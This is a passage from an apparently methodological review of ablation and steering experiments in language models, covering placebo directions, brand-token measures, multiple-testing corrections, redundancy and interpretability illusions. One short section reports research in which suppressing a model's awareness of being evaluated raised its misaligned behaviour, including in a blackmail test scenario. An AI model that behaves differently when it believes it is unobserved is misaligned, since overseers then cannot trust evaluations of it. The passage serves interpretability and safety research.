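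It is less clear that the improvement came from removing moral information, because reversing a direction does not remove it. If the model added some moral value to each price, reversing the direction would make it subtract the same amount, and the ratings would be no more accurate. Perhaps later layers added the moral content back and cancelled the reversed part. The researchers could test this by measuring how much of the direction is left at the final layer.

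### When unrelated directions also change behaviour

An unrelated direction isn't necessarily neutral. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a report in which the AI company Anthropic describes steering one of its models to suppress several directions for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppressing one of them, which contrasted tests with ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other directions and random controls had much smaller effects.

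The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the method on GLM-5, an openly available model, in a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. The news site gentic.news reports that directions from unrelated contrasts, such as one about shelf placement, changed the model's behaviour as much as the intended directions did. According to the site, this undermines the use of random or unrelated directions as a neutral control.

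If so, a change in the blackmail rate after steering is no evidence that evaluation awareness caused it. A targeted placebo is meant to test this rival explanation. But a secondary report deserves less weight than the experiments described above, and the result may not carry over to ablation. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction even if the model was not using it, while removing a shelf-placement direction from a prompt about blackmail would probably take away very little. The same direction could therefore be a demanding placebo for steering and a weak one for ablation.

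### When the placebo resembles the target

A targeted placebo can also be too strict. If it overlaps with the target, removing it also removes part of the target, so the two ablations will have similar effects even when the hypothesis is right.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this problem by steering the model Qwen3-14B. Their target was a direction for giving truthful answers instead of agreeing with the user, which they computed as the average difference within 128 pairs of examples. They compared it with three families of 320 placebos each, and adjusted the strength of every direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about equally.

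One family consisted of plain random directions, and another of random directions within the space of the top eight principal components. For the third, Luo and colleagues used a form of label shuffling, randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The target changed the logit gap between the two possible answers by 4.23.

| Placebo family | Effect that 5% of placebos exceeded | Placebos that exceeded the target | Placebos with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the target |
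|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Reversed signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The target passed the test against the first two families at the 0.01 level Luo and colleagues set in advance, but failed against the reversed-sign family ($p = 0.016$). All four placebos that exceeded the target had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it.

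This overlap arises because the sign reversals may not cancel what the pairs have in common. In the extreme case, every pair has the same difference $d$. Any average of $d$ and $-d$ is then a multiple of $d$, and scaling it to length one gives either the target or its exact opposite (unless the signs cancel completely). More generally, if $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the target direction, the typical size of the cosine is about

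$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}.$$

The formula predicts 0.61 for Luo and colleagues' target, and the measured value was 0.58. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the number of pairs cancels out of the formula. A cleaner contrast makes the problem worse, because the pairs then have more in common. The typical cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer.

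The sign of the overlap matters for steering but not for ablation. A placebo with cosine $c$ removes roughly a share $c^2$ of the target, if the rest of the placebo is unrelated to it. At a typical cosine of 0.58, this share averages about a third. A target ablation that does no better than such placebos may therefore still have a specific effect.

Even a modest overlap with the target can increase a placebo's effect. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 placebos by their cosine with the target. Placebos with cosines near zero averaged 29% of the target's effect, and those with cosines near 0.3 averaged 73%. The groups contained different mixtures of the three families, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

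Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosine between each placebo and the target alongside the $p$-value. A researcher can also plot the placebos' effects against $c^2$ to see how large the effect is where the overlap is close to zero. Subtracting the target from every placebo removes the overlap, but the resulting directions no longer come from the same procedure as the target. Discarding placebos that are too similar to the target is reasonable only if the researcher sets the similarity limit before seeing their effects.

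### Reading the two placebos together

If ablating the target direction has a larger effect than both kinds of placebo, that result is only as convincing as the placebos are. Checking unrelated outputs also matters, because a direction that changes many of them may be broader than its name suggests.

If ablating the target has a larger effect than ablating the random placebos but not the targeted ones, the researcher should check the targeted placebos' cosines with the target before rejecting the hypothesis. The opposite pattern, where the target's effect exceeds only that of the targeted placebos, is odd because a real direction normally has a larger effect than a random one. It can arise if the targeted placebos are hardly active on the test prompts, or if the random ones come from leading components that the model uses.

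| The target's effect exceeds | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| Both placebos | The output depends on this direction more than on random directions or the other real directions tested. The effect may still come from something else that the direction carries. |
| Only the random placebo | Removing a real direction has a larger effect than removing a random one, but there is no evidence that this particular concept matters. If the targeted placebos overlap with the target, the result is inconclusive. |
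| Only the targeted placebo | Random removals change the output as much, so the effect is not evidence for the hypothesis. The researcher should check whether the targeted placebos were too weak or the random ones too strong. |
| Neither placebo | There is no evidence that the output depends on this direction in particular. This does not prove that the concept is irrelevant, because the model may represent it in other directions too. |

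## How should the size of an effect on brand-name tokens be read?

No published study appears to have removed a direction from a language model and measured the effect on brand-name tokens against placebos. In the closest experiment, Yan, Wu and Le (*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied how film recommendations change when a conversation hints at the user's race, gender or age. They compared conversations containing such hints with matched neutral ones, each ending with the same request for five films. For each kind of hint, they averaged the difference in internal activations between the two versions and used this average as the direction to remove.

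Yan and colleagues varied the strength of the removal up to 5. Strength 5 reverses the vector's component along the direction and makes it four times as large, instead of removing it. In Qwen3-8B, with hints about race and age, the share of films that GPT-4o labelled as race-associated fell by 0.128 at strength 5, or about 0.6 of a film in a list of five. A random direction changed the share by 0.001. Yan and colleagues describe this control as matched in norm. If they mean only that both directions have length one, the random direction probably changed the vectors much less than the tested direction did.

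In conversations with two kinds of hint, removing the direction for one hint also serves as a targeted placebo for the other. In Mistral-7B, with hints about race and gender, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169, while removing the race direction lowered it by 0.009. The method was less selective in one case with Qwen3-8B, where a single removal lowered the race-associated share by 0.130 and the age-associated share by 0.104.

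The result also depended on the measure. Removing the race direction in Mistral changed which films the model recommended, moving their plot summaries 0.226 away from a reference answer in cosine distance, a large effect by the study's standards. But the share of race-associated films, which the direction was supposed to control, did not fall at any strength.

### Choosing a measure

The same problem arises with brand names. Suppose the running shoe prompt has four possible first tokens: "Brooks" at 40%, and "Nike", "Sure" and "I" at 20% each. The last two begin replies such as "I'd suggest...". The table shows three invented ablations.

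| What the ablation does | Probability of "Brooks" | Change in Brooks–Nike logit difference | Log-odds shift of "Brooks" | Rank of "Brooks" | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the "Brooks" logit by 1 | 19.7% | −1.00 | −1.00 | 4th | 0.11 |
| Lowers both brand logits by 1 | 23.7% | 0 | −0.76 | 3rd | 0.12 |
| Moves 14 points from "Sure" to "I" | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1st | 0.13 |

The logit difference measures the model's preference between two brands. It doesn't detect the effect of the second ablation, which makes the model less likely to answer with any brand name. A model could plausibly have a direction for brand names in general. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found inside language models, lists a feature in GPT-2 small that a language model labelled "mentions of brand names".

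The log-odds shift compares "Brooks" with everything else the model might write:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{u\neq t} e^{z_u}.$$

It registers both of the first two ablations but can't distinguish them, so a researcher should report it together with the logit difference.

Divergence measures how much the whole distribution changed, usually as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_t p_t\log(p_t/p'_t)$, where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the probabilities before and after the removal. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare ablations of different sizes. Divergence is useful for detecting general damage, but in the table it is largest for the ablation that affects neither brand.

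A drop in a brand name's probability is easier to interpret when we also know which tokens gained the lost probability. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, found that ablating gender-related neurons made personal pronouns less likely, as expected, but made verbs more likely in the same position. If "Brooks" loses probability to "Saucony", the model has changed its recommendation, but if it loses probability to "the", the model may no longer be answering the question properly.

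Rank is easy to understand but coarse. The probability of "Brooks" can fall from 60% to 30% while it stays first. A fall from 31% to 30% can
move it to second.

A log-odds shift and a change in probability can also give very different impressions of the same effect. A shift of −0.5 always multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

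| Before | After a shift of −0.5 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | −0.8 |
| 50% | 37.8% | −12.2 |
| 90% | 84.5% | −5.5 |

The log-odds shift is the better measure for comparing brands that start at different probabilities, because lowering a token's logit by a fixed amount shifts its log-odds equally from any starting point. The change in probability is better for judging practical importance, since losing 12 recommendations in 100 matters to a shoe company and losing one in 125 probably doesn't. Reporting the starting probability lets readers convert one measure into the other.

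Averaging log-odds over prompts can make a negligible change in recommendations look large. Suppose the probability of "Brooks" stays at 50% on one prompt and falls from 0.01% to 0.001% on another. The average log-odds shift is −1.15, although the model recommends Brooks almost as often as before. The researcher can avoid this by deciding in advance to use only prompts where the brand's probability starts above, say, 1%.

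The share of generated answers that name the brand is the measure closest to what a user sees, but it is noisy. With 100 sampled answers and a true share of 38%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The sampled share can also differ from the model's probabilities for reasons other than noise. Parikh used both methods to measure how often three models picked a particular brand from a list. For OLMo 3 7B, preference optimization raised the share from 37% to 51% when measured by log-probability, but only from 34% to 36% in sampled answers. An ablation that changes the probabilities may therefore need to be checked on generated text too.

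### A constructed example

In this invented example, a researcher removes the "specialist brand" direction from a model's internal activations on 200 prompts that ask for a running shoe. The log-odds of "Brooks" change by −0.60 on average. The researcher then repeats the removal with 199 random directions, matched to the target for the variance they remove. Their average effect is −0.05, and none of them has an effect as extreme as the target's, so $p = 1/200 = 0.005$.

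The researcher also removes a targeted placebo, the direction for rare versus common names from the previous section, and its effect is −0.45. Without this comparison, the researcher would conclude that the target has a large and highly significant effect.

| Direction removed | Log-odds shift | "Brooks", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | −0.05 | 48.8% |
| Rare versus common names | −0.45 | 38.9% |
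| Specialist brand (target) | −0.60 | 35.4% |

Only −0.15, a quarter of the raw effect, is specific to the target. The raw effect lowers the odds of "Brooks" by 45%, and the specific part lowers them by 14%. The $p$-value of 0.005 does not apply to the specific part, because it comes from comparing the target only with random directions.

Calling −0.15 "the part due to specialist brands" would still overstate the result. The subtraction compares two separate removals, and their effects need not add up. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that two kinds of hint in the prompt together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. The researcher can test for this by removing both directions at once. If the joint effect is about −1.05, the two directions contribute separately, and the target's own contribution may be larger in magnitude than −0.15. If it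 is about −0.60, removing the rare-name direction has no further effect once the target is removed, so the two removals probably disrupt the same process.

### Uncertainty in the difference

The difference of −0.15 needs its own confidence interval. Both removals use the same prompts, so the researcher can subtract one shift from the other for each prompt, which cancels whatever makes some prompts more sensitive than others. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{200}\approx 0.057$, and the 95% interval runs from −0.26 to −0.04.

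For generated answers, the matching test is McNemar's, which counts only the prompts on which two removals gave different outcomes. Davide and Collovà used it for their 25 falsehoods. On all 11 such prompts, removing the target corrected the falsehood and removing the random direction did not. If either removal were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split this uneven would have a probability of $2\times(1/2)^{11}\approx 0.001$. The target's correction rate of 44% is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 63%.

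Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the 200 shoe prompts are really 20 situations (a first marathon, a knee injury and so on), each in ten wordings. If differences within a situation correlate at 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9\times 0.3}\approx 1.9$. The interval then runs from about −0.38 to 0.08, which includes zero. Treating situations as the sampling units accounts for this correlation. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of which brands models name in several industries, has 36,140 rows from only 250 queries, and clusters its standard errors by query for this reason.

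The brand is a sampling unit too. Two hundred prompts about running shoes can support a claim about "Brooks", but they amount to one observation for a claim about specialist brands in general. Suppose the specific effect varies between brands with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 12 brands, the standard error of the average is at least $0.4/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.12$, however many prompts each brand has. A mixed model accounts for both sources of variation by estimating the variation between brands and between prompts separately.

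Neither interval accounts for how the result depends on the choice of targeted placebo. Another real direction might have given −0.20 or −0.65. Suppose the researcher builds eight targeted placebos and one of them has a larger effect than the target. By the same counting rule as for random placebos, $p = (1+1)/(8+1)\approx 0.22$, so there is no good evidence that the target is special among real directions. This can happen even when the interval for one particular placebo excludes zero.

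### Testing many components and brands

A researcher who removes 20 principal components in turn and measures 15 brands each time runs 300 tests. Even if no component affects any brand, about 15 of those tests will be significant at the 0.05 level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Reaching that level takes 5,999 random directions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yan and colleagues used for their correlations, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, instead of the chance of any false positive. It sorts the $M$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number with

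$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q,$$

and $q$ is the share of false positives the researcher tolerates. With 300 tests, $q = 0.05$ and 199 placebos, a result at the minimum of 0.005 passes only if at least 30 tests reach that minimum. Too few placebos can therefore hide a real effect.

A method that takes less computation is to repeat the whole search with random directions. In each repetition, the researcher draws 20 perpendicular random directions, measures their effects on all 15 brands, divides each brand's effects by their usual spread, and records only the largest result. With 199 repetitions, a real component whose scaled effect exceeds every recorded maximum has $p = 0.005$ for the entire search. The method also accounts for correlations between effects on rival brands, which Bonferroni ignores.

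Correcting the $p$-value does not correct the estimated size of the effect. If 20 components have a true specific effect of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.057, the largest estimate in the expected direction will be about 0.11 on average from noise alone. A specific effect of −0.15 is therefore much less impressive if the researcher picked the best of 20 components. Measuring the chosen component again on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its effect.

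Published work often leaves some of this selection uncorrected. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and hint, and for each reported the removal strength that lowered the targeted share most. Seven of the 18 reductions were significant, more than the one or so expected by chance at the 0.05 level, but choosing the strength this way makes each reduction look somewhat larger than it is. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which compares methods for tracing a prediction to the input tokens, reports a paired difference and a 95% interval for each comparison. It picks the best method of each kind from its main results before testing them, so the intervals don't reflect that choice.

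Cho and colleagues set a stricter standard in their study of moral and economic value. Besides the comparison with control tasks, they required a change to differ from the result without ablation and to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also repeated each analysis on 1,000 random subsets of 34 trials to estimate how much the result varies between subsets. These repetitions aren't independent experiments, so a test that counted them as such would give a $p$-value that is far too small.

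### What makes brand names difficult

Many brand names consist of several tokens. A score for the first token of "New Balance" also includes "New York". Parikh's sum of log-probabilities covers the full name:

$$\log P(\text{name}) = \sum_{k}\log P(\text{token}_k \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}).$$

Long names usually have lower probabilities, so Parikh compares "Singapore Airlines" with itself across training stages. The same comparison can be made before and after an ablation. But each extra token is another place where the ablation can lower the name's probability, so a researcher should check which token was affected. If the model still begins "Sauc" as often as before but no longer completes "Saucony", the ablation has damaged the model's spelling of the name without changing its recommendation.

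A different problem arises when an ablation shifts probability between variants of a name. Suppose the model writes "Brooks" with probability 30% and "BROOKS" with 10%, and an ablation changes both to 20%. The brand's total probability is still 40%, but the log-odds of "Brooks" alone have fallen by 0.54, nearly as much as in the constructed example. The researcher should add the probabilities of the variants before taking logs. The sum must not include "Brooks Running", because the probability of "Brooks" already includes every longer reply that starts with it.

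Models may also respond differently to different forms of the same name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested which news sources models prefer. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, 53% when it gave its X handle, and 51% when it gave the URL of its X page. An effect on a brand's name may therefore not carry over to its web address or a product line.

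Some brand names, such as Apple, Subway and Monster, are also ordinary words. Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) searched for companies in the training text of the openly released model OLMo 2. "Root", the name of an insurance company, occurred 11.8 million times, but none of the 48 documents sampled came from the insurer. They were about plant roots, square roots and root causes. Fractl is a marketing agency that sells tools for this kind of analysis, so its results deserve some caution. If removing a direction makes "Apple" less likely after a question about laptops, the researcher can check whether it also makes "apple" less likely after a question about fruit.

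Fame is probably the most serious confound. Malthouse and colleagues found that Google search interest was a better predictor of how prominently models recommended a brand than news mentions, advertising spending or Wikipedia views. But the models often left out large brands when the prompt named only a product category, and more specific questions showed that they had information about brands they rarely recommended. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions inside the model that detect whether it recognises an entity, such as a person or place. A "specialist brand" direction could therefore partly be a direction for names that the model recognises less well.

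An answer can also identify a brand without naming it. A description of a contoured bottle with a red label and white script identifies Coca-Cola, but a search for the name would miss it. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska et al., 2026) tests whether methods can remove a brand from a model's answers, with a benchmark of more than 5,300 prompts about 20 brands. To catch such descriptions, it uses a language model to judge both names and indirect cues. These cues hardly matter in one-word answers, but in longer ones an ablation could remove every mention of "Coca-Cola" while the model goes on describing the product.

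Their benchmark also includes requests such as "List some German car brands" to catch methods that suppress a whole product category along with the target brand. Ablating a brand direction needs the same check.

### Which tokens to compare with

An effect on "Brooks" is easier to interpret beside the effects on matched tokens. Comparing it with the effects on rival brands helps show whether the ablation changed the choice of brand or the model's willingness to name one at all. But probabilities sum to one, so if only the logit for "Brooks" changes and its probability falls from 50% to 35.4%, every other token's probability rises by 29%. A rise for "Nike" is therefore no evidence that the direction had been suppressing "Nike". Logit differences between pairs of rivals avoid this problem.

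Invented names help separate the effect of a company's reputation from the effect of the letters in its name. Fractl found that its model correctly completed "SignWell offers" with electronic signatures, but gave the same completion for SignMos, a company that doesn't exist. It then invented names for 113 real companies, some of which shared the opening of the real name. On a log scale, spelling strengthened the link between a name and the right product category by 0.23 on average, compared with 1.11 for being a real company. The effect of being real was in the expected direction for 92 of the 113 companies, and the spelling effect for only 67. A split at least as uneven as 67 to 46 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of a spelling effect.

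Invented names need checking because a plausible one may already belong to a company. For its skincare experiments, *Incumbent Advantage* generated names, searched the web for existing uses, and discarded any that the models identified as familiar, which left 36. In an ablation, a model would almost never produce an invented name on its own, so the prompt should list it among the options, next to real brands with the same number of tokens.

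Generic nouns of similar frequency test whether the direction affects common or rare words in general. They should also match the brand name in token count and part of speech. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) checked both factors in studying a different problem, the similarity between models' representations. It repeated its word-frequency analysis with only single-token words, then with only nouns, and got consistent results. For an ablation, each noun also needs its own prompt, on which it starts at about the same probability as the brand. "Kettle" is an unlikely answer to a question about running shoes, so we would learn little from a shift in its probability if it started at one in a million.

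### How much brand answers vary without an ablation

The effects in the constructed example can be compared with the effect of rewording a prompt. Parikh compared the brand that models most often name with the one they most often pick after giving recommendations, for products where the two differ (Nike and Brooks for running shoes). In Tulu 3 8B, changing prompts like "Name a running shoe brand" to "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" moved the log-odds towards the picked brand by 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the stage of training. The raw effect of 0.60 in the constructed example is about a quarter to a third of that, and the specific effect of 0.15 is less than a tenth. The comparison is rough because Parikh measured the odds between two brands, while the example uses the odds of one brand against everything else.

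Context can matter even more. Khan and colleagues found that models chose Best Buy over other shops in 51% of comparisons for groceries and 97% for electronics, a difference of 3.4 in log-odds. Fractl asked Claude Haiku eight times to name companies that offer "frontend deployment platforms", and all eight answers included Vercel. When the phrase was "web hosting software", no answer included it. So an ablation effect measured with one phrase could be absent with another that means nearly the same thing.

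The choice of model affects brand naming about as much as the targeted placebo does in the constructed example. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the odds that Gemini 3 Flash named a given brand were 0.64 times those for GPT-5.2 (a log-odds difference of −0.45) when empty answers were excluded, and 0.76 times (−0.27) when they were counted as naming no brand. If an ablation makes a model return more empty answers or refusals, the way they are counted can likewise change the measured effect, so the researcher should decide how to count them before seeing the results.

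The importance of a brand name also depends on what else the prompt contains. In *Incumbent Advantage*'s skincare experiments, the real brand always won when the products were otherwise identical, but an invented rival needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half of the head-to-head comparisons. Across a wider range of conditions, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in ranking, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%. Ablating brand information would probably have a large effect when the products are otherwise identical and almost none when one is clearly better. A researcher who tests only otherwise identical products will overestimate how much brand information matters in ordinary shopping questions.

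Percentages of variance can also mislead because they depend on the total. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. The outcome was a sentiment classifier's score for the whole answer, which doesn't show whether the model recommended the brand. In a corrected analysis, the language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for 1.5%. Without the English answers, the shares were 5.1% and 2.2%. The brand's share rose although its variance fell by 47%, because the total variance fell more. An ablation's share of variance would likewise depend on which prompts the researcher included, so the researcher should also report the absolute shift.

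Automated scores of long answers can also reflect side effects of an ablation. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.511 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on a sentiment measure, but 0.043 higher once they were cut to the length of Gemini's. An ablation that only shortens answers could make a model appear less enthusiastic about a brand. Comparing answers at equal length would guard against this.

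## When does an ablation point to the wrong place?

Suppose removing the "specialist brand" direction lowers the probability of "Brooks" by more than either kind of placebo does. The answer then depends on that direction in some way, but the model may represent specialist brands somewhere else. A removal can also leave the probability of "Brooks" unchanged even though the model uses the specialist-brand information.

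### Removals that miss what the model uses

The model may hold the information in more than one place. *Steering the Language Axis* removed the direction that best separates Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5-2B, one layer at a time. With Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the characters in the output were Chinese before the removal. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer left that share unchanged, but removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removal at the last layer cut the share from 93.4% to 26%.

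A researcher who tested only the early and middle layers would have concluded that the direction doesn't matter. More likely, later layers restored the language using other directions that also encode it. The study itself suggests this redundancy, because the model often kept its output language after the direction was removed, especially with Spanish.

The result at the last layer has weaknesses too. Steering there often produced repetitive text, and the study reports random controls for steering but not for removal. The removal was also centred on a mean over both languages, so it moved each vector to a point midway between Chinese and English, which isn't the same as removing the language.

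Later layers can also compensate for an ablation by doing something they don't normally do, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) named the Hydra effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes it as usually dormant backup components becoming active when a researcher ablates an earlier component. Suppose removing a direction directly lowers the logit for "Brooks" by 2.0, and later blocks respond by raising it by 1.7. The measured effect is only −0.3, although the model relied on the direction in the unedited run.

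Information may also be spread over many directions, as fine-grained part of speech was in BERT, or take a form that linear methods can't find. Suppose a layer represents specialist brands as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and general brands as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and LEACE removes nothing. A later feed-forward block can still separate the groups by whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Deleting either coordinate would destroy the distinction, but neither method would identify a coordinate to delete.

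### What remains in the token embeddings

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested whether methods that erase knowledge from feed-forward layers leave some of it in the input token embeddings. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and cannabis. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be combined with the older methods.

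For each concept, they collected the tokens in 300 Wikipedia sentences about it and 300 unrelated sentences. They then approximated the embedding of each token $t$ as a sum of shared directions $z_i$:

$$e_t \approx \sum_i Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

Each direction could contribute to only 1% of the tokens, so that it would represent something specific. Suslik and colleagues selected the set $F$ of directions that mainly concept tokens used, had a language model check them, and subtracted their contributions:

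$$e_t' = e_t - \delta\sum_{i\in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is the strength of the edit. The edit changed at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

Before any edit, Llama correctly answered 84.4% of multiple-choice questions about the concepts, compared with 25% expected from guessing. EMBER alone lowered this to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding lowered it only to 69.6%, and adding noise lowered it to 76.9%. These controls make it unlikely that disturbing those tokens in just any way would have lowered accuracy as much as EMBER did.

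One of the feed-forward methods removes directions from the weights of many layers, much like the ablations described earlier. Llama's accuracy was 43.8% after this method alone and 29.1% with EMBER added. Suslik and colleagues also retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept to see how much knowledge came back. RMU, in the table, moves the model's representations of the concept towards random vectors, and CRISP suppresses features that are active on texts about the concept.

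| Model and method | After erasure | After retraining | With EMBER, after erasure | With EMBER, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 22.2% | 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 26.9% | 52% |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 29.9% | 47% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 29.2% | 42% |

The first row is the most informative. RMU reduced Llama's accuracy to chance with or without EMBER, so the unlearning looked equally complete in both versions. Retraining then restored far more of the knowledge in the version without EMBER, whose embeddings were intact.

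This shows that the embeddings help the model recover the knowledge, but not that they contain it. The embedding of "Hogwarts" might hold facts about the school, or later layers might only need it to look those facts up. Damaging it would make relearning harder in either case.

The question format also affects the result. After CRISP, Llama answered 4.8% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 36.9% of multiple-choice ones. A researcher who used only open-ended questions would have overestimated how much the method had erased.

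### Removals that find the wrong thing

Removing a component can have a large effect because it produces vectors that never occur in the model's normal operation. Setting the component to its mean instead helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the amounts of two directions always rise and fall together, between 0 and 4. If both are 4 and the researcher sets one to its mean of 2, each amount is ordinary but the combination never normally occurs. Later layers may respond to that combination in ways unrelated to the lost information.

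A direction may also carry several features, so ablating it may make "Brooks" less likely by removing a feature other than the one being studied. Targeted placebos reveal this only if the researcher thought of that other feature.

Third, the direction may lie upstream of the representation the researcher wants. GPT-2 small can complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once ("Mary" if John is the one giving). According to earlier work that Makelov and colleagues build on, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it into the answer.

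Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8. When they replaced its value with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, the model chose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The direction carries a position, and the name reaches the final token later, but a researcher who saw only that an edit made "Mary" less likely might conclude that the direction represents Mary.

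### The interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues also describe an "interpretability illusion", in which an edit along a direction changes the output as if it had changed a feature, although the model does not normally use that direction to represent the feature.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes $x$ to the output.

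The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ excludes the third value. For an input of 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along $v$ with the one from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5, as if the input had changed. Removing the component is just as misleading because it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), whose output is 0, so the direction seems to carry the whole signal. Both edits transfer variation from the first value to the second. Removing either of those values alone would not change the output.

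The same thing can happen inside a feed-forward block. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden values of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after it, each so that swapping the value along it between sentences would have the largest possible effect. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

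| What they swapped | Feed-forward hidden values | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next step can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, swapping one direction had a large effect, although swapping all of the block's activations, including that direction, did not reduce the gap at all. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A search can therefore find an effective direction even in a block that has learned nothing.

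Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often include an ignored part. They also consider the evidence weak because swapping the feed-forward direction changed the chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with success rates of around 85% in their own work on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same function, so one can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer.

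Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test in the second row of the table. They apply it in the toy network to the third hidden value, which does carry the signal, and find that this value keeps only 20% of its effect. But they get this figure because they don't rescale the remaining part of the direction to length one. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, and the swap from 5 into 1 then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect survives. The illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction can influence it. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge whether the test is a good one.

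The risk is smaller for most of the ablations described so far. Everything the model computes at a token position passes through the residual stream, so a direction there is less likely to bypass the normal route. Directions from PCA or group means are also safer than directions trained to have an effect. In the toy network, PCA and group means both give $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which includes the value that carries the signal and excludes the dormant one.

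### Different directions, same effect

In the toy network, removing any one of $(0, 0, 1)$, $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ or $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ makes the output zero for every input, so measuring the output after removal cannot show which of the three the network uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general argument of this kind about steering. For a small edit, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the logits by about

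$$\Delta z \approx \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each logit responds to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding $v + v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent and behaviour alone can't identify the "true" one.

The argument assumes that the outputs change smoothly, that the edit is small enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. Because $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, the proof also needs a $v_0$ that does not affect the outputs on any prompt. Such a vector may not exist. Makelov and colleagues looked for a part of GPT-2 small's residual stream that affects no later component, and found none. The equivalence is therefore probably approximate in real models.

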